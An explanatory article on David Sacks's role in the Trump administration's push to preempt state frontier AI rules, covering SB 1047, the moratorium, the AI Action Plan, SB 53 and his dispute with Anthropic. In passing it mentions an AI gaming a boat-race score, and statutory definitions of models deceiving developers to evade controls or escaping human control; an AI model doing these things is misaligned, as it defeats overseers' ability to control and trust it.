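# David Sacks and the Trump administration's push to preempt state frontier AI rules

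## David Sacks and California's SB 1047

David Sacks is an American venture capitalist who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency from January 2025 to March 2026. In that role he helped lead a campaign to stop US states from writing their own rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Lawmakers usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. The campaign included a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a public quarrel with the AI company Anthropic, an executive order and several federal bills. Most of the arguments on both sides go back to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that failed before Sacks took office.

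Part of the dispute is about who should write the rules. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Since 1978, for example, a federal statute has kept the states from regulating airline fares. Sacks argued for a single national standard in a television interview reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025). "You have 50 different states running in 50 different directions," he said, adding that small companies would find it hard to comply. Critics of state AI laws call these differing rules a patchwork.

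The other dispute is about timing, or whether rules should apply before or after harm occurs. Before-harm rules impose duties in advance, such as testing whether a new model can help someone build a biological weapon before releasing it. After-harm rules cover liability and enforcement once damage has occurred, as when a hospital loses its records in an AI-run cyberattack and sues the developer. A person can hold any combination of views on the two disputes, and might want Congress to write strict before-harm rules, for example. But a federal law that preempts the states' before-harm rules without replacing them also settles the timing, because it leaves mostly lawsuits after the damage is done.

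### Sacks's career and offices

Sacks was an early executive at PayPal. He founded the workplace network Yammer, which Microsoft bought for $1.2 billion in 2012, and co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. He is better known as a co-host of All-In, a podcast about technology, business and politics. In June 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home that brought in about $12 million, and in July he spoke at the Republican National Convention. Trump named him "White House AI & Crypto Czar" on 5 December and, as Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) reported, also chose him to lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In his statement, Trump promised a legal framework for the crypto industry and American leadership in AI.

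Sacks was a special government employee, a status that lets an outsider work for the government for up to 130 days a year, with or without pay. He needed no Senate confirmation and faced lighter financial disclosure rules. The lobbying firm ML Strategies noted that he would stay at his venture fund while he advised, which critics saw as a conflict of interest. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argued in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that Sacks, with his "extensive AI and crypto investments," had steered policy to benefit the industry.

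Sacks and Craft Ventures partly answered the critics by selling their direct cryptocurrency holdings before he took office, though he kept investments in crypto startups. The sale does not address the complaint about AI investments. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expressed confidence in the integrity of such appointees. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Crypto-AI Czar Is Longtime Critic of Tech Regulation* (2024) described Sacks as lacking deep ties to either industry and valued by investors for his long scepticism about regulation. If that is right, his investments probably influence his views on AI rules less than the critics suppose, but they could still create a conflict of interest even if he would hold the same views without them.

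Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026 and stayed on as co-chair of the science council, alongside Michael Kratsios. Accounts conflict over who succeeded him on AI, with some naming Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, came under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with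 inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheaper models.

The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. It excluded harm from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

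Before training began, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers;
- build the capability to shut down promptly the training run and every copy under its own control;
- write a safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, put senior staff in charge of it, and publish a redacted copy.

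Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the attorney general. The company would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), within 72 hours. The bill protected employees who reported violations and required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

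The attorney general could sue for a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. But the fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer only failed to publish its protocol, the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance but could not collect the percentage fine. SB 1047 therefore imposed duties before any harm occurred but reserved most of its financial penalties for afterward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

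The bill passed both chambers by wide margins. The state senate first approved it 32–1 in May. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, noted that vote in *California's Senate Bill 1047* and urged listeners to spread the word about the bill. The Assembly passed the amended text 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate agreed 30–9 the next day, according to the bill's entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some press reports gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, but FastDemocracy's roll call lists 48 ayes.

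### The case against it, and the replies

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported. What Sacks himself made of it in 2024 is hard to document. All-In took up California's plans on 10 May, with Altman as the guest, but the attack came from another host, apparently David Friedberg. In Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, which labels the voices only by number, that host complains that the government would audit a model's weights and "then you need their check mark" to deploy it. Sacks, offered a question a minute earlier, let a co-host go first. His objections to state rules are far better documented from his time in office. (The bill that passed in August had no check mark in it. Private auditors would have reviewed compliance, and no official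 had to approve a release.)

Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump later made a White House AI adviser, sided publicly with the bill's opponents. *SB 1047 passes the CA house we discuss*, from the newsletter and podcast he runs with Aarthi Ramamurthy, featured the a16z partner Martin Casado, whom the hosts credited with leading the opposition to the bill. The introduction mentions "the harms" the bill would bring and includes a promise to give the safety camp's arguments a fair hearing, "with my biases".

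Many opponents thought the harms too speculative to legislate about. Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* that The Economist had called belief in catastrophe "quasi-religious". Fortune (2024) reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, supported it. Wiener answered that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks. Altman did so on All-In. He had no catastrophic worries about a model at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, but he expected frontier systems capable of "significant global harm" before many years had passed, and he wanted an international agency to test the most powerful ones. Altman, whose company opposed SB 1047, therefore accepted that some testing should happen before harm occurs. He objected to the states doing it, and to legislators writing technical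 detail that would be out of date in a year.

Other opponents accepted the danger but thought the bill regulated the wrong people. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should pursue the person who commits a cyberattack, not the maker of the tool. An interviewer raised a related point in Semafor's *California leads in US efforts to rein in AI*, asking Wiener why the state should regulate companies that already restrained their models for fear of lawsuits. Wiener replied that some laboratories took safety less seriously than others, that outsiders did not know exactly what any of them was doing, and that "you need to have a standard".

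Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers had never been immune from liability, since the common law has no exception for harm caused by a computer. His point answers the fear that SB 1047 would invent liability for software, but it also means that the law already applied once harm had occurred. The bill's real addition was therefore the duties it imposed in advance. The case for those duties rests on the scale of the harms. Liability deters a company by making it pay, but the harms in the bill start at mass death or half a billion dollars in damage. At that scale, the company may be unable to pay and the victims may be dead.

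The most emotive argument against the bill concerned startups. The National Venture Capital Association's letter of opposition (2024) cited the more than 4,200 Californian AI startups that had raised money since 2020. More than 130 founders and the startup incubator Y Combinator warned that vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024). The $100 million threshold almost fully addresses the worry that the bill would regulate startups directly, since very few spend that much on one training run. Wiener made cost a trigger for many of the duties because of this worry, as AI Political Pulse's *AI policy flame wars* recounted. Altman told All-In that he would accept oversight limited to models trained on computers costing over $10 billion, because it would spare startups. That threshold is much higher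 than Wiener's, but it is also based on cost.

The indirect version of the argument is stronger. Many startups build on open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, and a company such as Meta might stop releasing them if it were held responsible for what others did with them. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies "controlled by a developer", so developers did not have to recall copies that others had downloaded. But the developer's duty of care extended to derivatives, including unmodified copies and some modified ones, and its protocol had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that has published its weights cannot watch for misuse of downloaded copies or withdraw access to them, as it could if it had kept the weights private. The bill required only reasonable care, and it is unclear how a court would have applied that standard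 to open weights.

Another objection was regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. One All-In host told Altman that OpenAI could afford lobbyists and compliance staff, and startups could not. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, answered that OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought the bill, which would be odd if it favored them. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. A company can oppose a law and still gain from it if its smaller rivals also have to comply, but here the smaller rivals fell below the bill's threshold. Anthropic's qualified support is the one fact that fits the capture argument, and Sacks later made a similar accusation against the company.

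OpenAI objected that the federal government, not a state, should handle frontier safety, and this objection outlasted the others. Mowshowitz agreed that federal action would have been best, but he backed the bill because he did not expect Congress to act. Congress could still have replaced SB 1047 with a national statute, since one section of the bill provided that it "does not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law".

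### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

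The complaint about size has some merit, since training cost is a crude proxy for danger. But it conflicts with the startups' complaint, because a law that covered small but dangerous models would have applied to the companies that the threshold exempted. Senator Wiener noticed this conflict and said in a statement from his office that the governor faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

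Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He therefore did not side with the bill's opponents on whether to regulate before harm occurs or whether a state should do it. He objected to the particular rule in SB 1047, and a year later he signed a narrower one, SB 53. In the meantime, as Wiener said on the day of the veto, developers of the most powerful models faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce.

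## The ten-year moratorium and the AI Action Plan

Less than eight months after Newsom's veto, the US House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing AI laws, including any like SB 1047, for ten years. The moratorium set no federal rules in place of the state laws. House Republicans had attached it to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending package that carried much of Trump's agenda. The package passed 215–214 on 22 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

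### The House text

The ban first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with AI. States could still pass AI laws, but neither they nor localities could enforce any law "regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Before the floor vote, Republicans changed "regulating" to "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating", confined the ban to systems "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties.

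The definitions covered much more than frontier models. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation would "materially influence or replace human decision making". An insurer's formula for setting premiums could qualify.

The text that the House passed, which the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reproduces, exempted a civil law only if it met all of these conditions:

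- its primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline procedures such as licensing and zoning in a way that helped people adopt it;
- it imposed no substantive requirement on AI, including any on design, performance, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way;
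- any fee or bond was reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

SB 1047 would have failed the first two. Its duties to build a shutdown capability, test for critical harm and publish a safety protocol were design, performance and documentation requirements that applied only to AI. Its fines were civil, so the criminal exemption would not have helped. Even if California had enacted the bill, the House text would have stopped the attorney general from suing a developer that released a dangerous model without testing it, and from collecting the fines that SB 1047 reserved for cases where someone had already come to harm. It would have suspended AI-specific rules that applied before harm as well as those that applied after it. Victims could probably still have sued for negligence, because negligence law applies to everyone.

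The same duties would have stayed enforceable if California had backed them with criminal penalties. The provision was meant to lighten the burden on developers, but it would have let states keep their rules by replacing civil fines with criminal penalties.

An ordinary fraud statute is harder to exempt than it should be. Suppose a company uses a chatbot to sell worthless insurance policies. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges because of the criminal exemption. But a civil suit by the state would rest on a statute whose purpose is to stop deception, not to help people adopt AI, so the statute would fail the first condition. It would have qualified as a general law if the conditions had been joined by "or" instead of "and".

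The suit would probably have gone ahead anyway, since a law that never mentions AI arguably does not regulate it. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* suggested that courts might read ambiguous language narrowly, because they presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law. AEI, a conservative think tank, published a similar reading, under which fraud and consumer protection statutes would still apply to AI companies. Laws that dealt more directly with AI were at greater risk. The Daily Signal reported that Tennessee's attorney general feared for the state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations.

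### From a ban to a condition on money

The Senate took up the package through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Under the Byrd Rule, however, any senator can object to a provision that has little to do with the budget, and the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, recommends whether it can stay. Waiving such an objection takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. A ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money. Fortune (2025) reported that even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who argued for a federal rule over "a patchwork of 50 states", was unsure that the ban could get through.

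Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee and became the provision's main sponsor, therefore rewrote it as a condition on a grant. Congress has long used grants to get results it does not impose directly. In 1984, for example, it pushed states to raise the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold part of their highway money. A state can refuse the money and keep its law, though a state that depends on the money is not very free to refuse. A grant condition is also easier to justify including in a budget bill because it concerns spending.

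Cruz chose the BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment) grant, a $42.45 billion federal programme that pays for internet connections in poorly served areas. His text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure and, as Roll Call (2025) reported, required states to pause their AI regulations to be eligible for it. The text also removed the House's exemption for criminal laws, as the advocacy group ARI (2025) pointed out.

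Senators then argued over how much money a state would lose. Cruz said only the new $500 million was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, put the figure at the full $42.45 billion in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She used Utah as an example because it requires businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI. The federal government had committed $317 million in broadband money to Utah, but the state had not yet passed it on to the companies that would build the networks. Cantwell argued that the Commerce Department could cancel that commitment and offer the money again with the moratorium attached, even if Utah wanted none of the new funds.

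The parliamentarian approved the provision in late June, surprising many insiders, but reopened her decision a few days later, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Cruz's next revision resolved part of the dispute by letting states that took none of the new money keep both their existing BEAD grants and their AI laws. Any state that took some of the new money would risk its entire BEAD grant if it kept enforcing AI laws.

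The funding condition was weakest in the states most likely to regulate frontier AI. According to Obsolete, BEAD money amounted to 22 percent of Montana's state budget but only 0.3 percent of New York's. California's share was about $1.9 billion, against an annual budget of about $327 billion, so it could have turned down the new money and enforced a law like SB 1047. Poorer and more rural states, many of them Republican and already less inclined to regulate AI, would have found the money harder to refuse.

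### Who backed it, and why

Sacks's documented role was to endorse the moratorium, which he called the "correct small government position" on X in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). The article also reported that he and Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, had praised the idea in private. Kratsios said at an event that month that a patchwork of state rules had "significant downsides". On 25 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the social media campaign for the moratorium. But a spokesperson for Kratsios's office said that it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill, and Vice President JD Vance was among those who predicted that the provision would be dropped from the bill.

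The idea predated the administration. Obsolete traced it to Adam Thierer, an analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 piece for R Street, while California was debating SB 1047. Cruz and Representative Jay Obernolte took up the idea in Congress, and lobbyists described a16z as one of the firms pushing hardest for it.

Supporters of the moratorium relied most on the argument that state laws formed a patchwork. Fred Humphries, a Microsoft vice president, warned of "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". But state AI laws differed more than they conflicted. When Obsolete asked supporters to name two laws that a company could not obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a prominent defender of the moratorium, replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a contradiction. AI Frontiers identified none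 either, but found that Colorado and Utah required different disclosures, so a company needed a separate compliance process for each, which cost startups relatively more.

That cost is the supporters' strongest argument, and Kratsios made the same point when he said that a national standard would help smaller companies. It justifies blocking state hiring or disclosure laws much better than it justifies blocking frontier rules. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June, required safety reports only from large AI laboratories, and SB 1047 had exempted cheap models. The burden of such laws falls on a few companies that can easily afford lawyers.

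Other supporters pointed to China. *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Caldwell, 2025) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the provision vital for national security. Obsolete countered that China regulated AI far more strictly than the United States and was still catching up quickly. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation loses the race, but it does not answer the complaint about fifty sets of rules, because China's rules are national.

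Cruz's precedent was the internet tax moratorium of 1998. At a hearing in May, covered in Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), he credited it with helping to produce the technology boom. But that law applied only to taxes, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. States could still regulate internet access in other ways.

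Opposition to the moratorium crossed party lines and included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In a letter to Congress, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators also opposed it. Exceptions included Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who backed the moratorium even though he had signed his state's own AI law.

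Most of these critics objected that Congress was offering nothing in place of the state laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that without a federal plan a moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds", with no state action and no national policy as a backstop. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) quotes Nathan Calvin, by then at the AI safety group Encode, as saying he would be "very excited" about a strong federal safety law that preempted the states. Even some supporters of the moratorium agreed in principle that federal rules should replace the state laws. Sacks wanted "a moderate and innovation-friendly regulatory regime at the federal level", and Obernolte had said in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing".

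The trade association TechNet expected the pause to help Congress write a national framework, but Calvin thought it would remove any leverage to get AI companies to negotiate. Calvin's prediction seems more likely, because the prospect of differing state laws is a main reason for companies to want a federal one, and a ten-year ban would have taken that reason away.

### The compromise and the 99–1 vote

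Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the provision from the start, partly to protect the ELVIS Act. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise, set out in the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*. It cut the pause to five years and kept the link to BEAD. It also contained a savings clause, which listed state laws exempt from the pause, including general laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. They replaced the troublesome "and" with an "or", which made an ordinary fraud statute much safer than under the House text. Laws that applied specifically to AI, like SB 1047, got no such protection.

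The savings clause protected a listed law only if it addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A chatbot company facing a child-safety suit could have argued that the law burdened it too heavily, and a judge would have had to decide. The clause also covered only "generally applicable" laws, so it was unclear whether a child-safety law written specifically for chatbots would survive. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the burden test could bring a flood of lawsuits and create a new patchwork.

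Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. She said on the Senate floor that Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Cruz told senators that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", blamed outside interests for its collapse, and then urged the chamber to remove the provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Cantwell removing it. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

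The margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, and once he had given up, his allies had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. A better guide is the position a week earlier, when at least four Republican senators had told Bloomberg they had reservations. Together with every Democrat, four would have been just enough to remove the ban. Blackburn objected only conditionally, saying that Congress could not block state laws "until" it passed preemptive federal legislation on children's safety and privacy. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, also concluded that near-unanimous opposition to a ban on state AI laws was not the reason the moratorium failed.

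The defeat was still serious because supporters could not hold their own party together even under reconciliation, which needed only a simple majority. An ordinary bill would need 60 votes. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July the White House published its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Its introduction carries the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, so the plan is stronger evidence of Sacks's official position than Cruz's provision. The plan made recommendations to federal agencies and did not itself preempt any state law.

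The AI Action Plan was milder towards states than the moratorium. It advised against sending federal AI money to states whose "burdensome" rules would waste it, but it also left room for states to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The White House did not define "burdensome" or "prudent". The plan asked agencies with discretionary AI money to consider "a state's AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective. For instance, an agency choosing between two states for an AI training grant could favour the one with fewer rules.

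Like Cruz's proposal, the plan used federal funding to discourage state AI regulation, but it gave officials more discretion. Cruz's text specified what a state had to give up and for how long. Under the plan, a governor could not know in advance which bill would cost the state money, and that uncertainty might deter cautious states more than a clear rule would. A December 2025 executive order applied the plan's approach to BEAD.

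The plan also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI laws interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. If the FCC found that they did, it could try to preempt them without a vote in Congress. The case for preempting a law like SB 1047 this way looks weak, since testing a model for bioweapons risk has little to do with running a communications network.

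The plan nevertheless contained more on frontier safety than the fight over state laws would suggest. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". It named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which were also among SB 1047's critical harms. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body once called the AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for these risks. The Institute for Law & AI welcomed this passage and the plan's support for interpretability, the study of how models produce their outputs.

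Sacks had therefore endorsed looking for catastrophic risks before anyone was hurt. But the evaluations were a voluntary partnership, and the plan did not require developers to submit models for testing, publish safety protocols or hold back models that did badly. It also asked for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden, to ensure that they did not advance theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation". The review could also weaken federal enforcement after harm had occurred.

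The plan was stricter about biology. It called for requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and for enforcing this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The rule would be binding and would apply before any harm occurred. The government would impose it as a condition of grants, the method Cruz had tried to use to suspend the states' AI laws.

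## Sacks's dispute with Anthropic over acting before harm

On 29 September 2025, two months after the White House published its AI Action Plan, California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the kind of law that the moratorium would have blocked. The bill, which Anthropic had endorsed, was a narrower successor to SB 1047 by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Within weeks Sacks accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win rules that suited it. The underlying disagreement was about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts.

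### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

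A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects the model's weights and uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

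A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a new model. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 sets no safety standard. Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own framework but not for writing a weak one. The law also lacks the ban on dangerous releases and the compulsory audit that were in SB 1047.

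Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's weights, for instance, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The exception is when a model, outside of a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

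Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 1047 reserved most of its fines for cases of actual or imminent harm. But the sum is tiny for the companies concerned. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, reported that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

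### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, writing that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading laboratories already did. It preferred the bill's disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and feared that if disclosure stayed voluntary, laboratories would be tempted to cut back their safety programmes to compete.

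Sacks's attack came a month later, in response to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair, but AI, he wrote, is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He pointed to signs that Anthropic's newest model was aware of its situation, and to a 2016 AI system that learned to drive a boat in circles, repeatedly setting it on fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

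Clark's proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, and he wanted the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. But one passage fits Sacks's reading of him. Clark expected that there would "surely be some crisis", noted that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted transparency rules in place beforehand.

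Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that the company had opposed only one provision of Trump's tax and spending bill, the moratorium, and had long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, he wrote, because "we can't wait for Congress to act". He added that the law exempted companies with revenues below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important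 customers. He said little about how dangerous AI is.

### Testing the capture charge

Sacks's charge combines three claims: Anthropic exaggerates the danger, the rules it supports burden smaller rivals, and Anthropic gains from them.

In August 2025, Sacks had declared that "Doomer narratives were wrong", using a pejorative for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his evidence: five major American companies were competing vigorously, no single one had all the power, and open models would probably play a large part. This fairly answers the fear that one company will dominate, but it does little to answer the fears behind SB 53, because more competitors and more open models could also put dangerous abilities into more hands. Clark's examples, for their part, showed that developers do not fully control their systems, which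 is a reason to study those systems closely but falls well short of showing that mass death is likely.

Anthropic could have exaggerated the risks of AI without intending to deceive anyone. Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, judged that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Sacks later moved some way towards this view. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he conceded on All-In in March 2026 that Anthropic's motive might be ideological. Anthropic could still profit from a bad rule if it were sincere, but its sincerity would weaken Sacks's accusation that it was pursuing a strategy.

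The claim about smaller rivals is easier to check, because SB 53's thresholds are numbers. Here is how they would apply to three invented companies:

| Company | Computing it used (operations) | Revenue last year | Main duties under SB 53 | Maximum state fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup that adapts an existing model | 10^24 | $20 million | None | None |
| Startup that trains its own frontier model | 2 × 10^26 | $20 million | Short report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protection | None |
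| Large laboratory | 2 × 10^26 | $5 billion | All of these, plus a safety framework, risk summaries and reports on internal use | $1 million per violation |

A startup that adapts another company's model appears to be exempt even if the original developer used more than 10^26 operations, since the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing that the company itself used. A startup that trains its own model above that threshold has to publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Amodei was slightly wrong to say that the law applies only to the largest companies, but a startup with enough money for such a training run can easily afford to write the report.

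If anything, the revenue test is too generous. A laboratory with billions of dollars in investment but no sales would face only the law's lighter requirements, no matter how dangerous its model was.

Anthropic probably does gain something from SB 53. It had already published a safety framework, so compliance costs it little, and the law stops competitors from saving money by disclosing less. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) noted that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. But the competitors that have to catch up are companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, not the startups Sacks wanted to protect.

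Little evidence supports Sacks's charge that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 the year before, and Anthropic gave that bill only cautious support. Sacks's main example of a harmful state law was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by AI systems.

The capture charge would be stronger against a licensing system. If a government agency had to approve every frontier model, large companies could wait for approval more easily than small ones. Sacks said in March that Anthropic wanted such a "permissioning regime" for models and chips. In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". In the post that set off the August exchange, Amodei wrote, as Kahn recounted, that Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed the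 leading companies and favoured smaller ones. SB 53 fits that description. It creates no queue, because a developer may publish its report and release its model at the same time.

### The cost of fifty light laws

Sacks had a better argument that does not depend on Anthropic's motives. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that, after SB 53 had passed, he conceded on All-In that the law was not bad by itself. He said the problem would come when every state had its own reports and deadlines. Even the European Union, he said, had tried to bring its rules under one authority: "We're gonna have 50. They're gonna have one."

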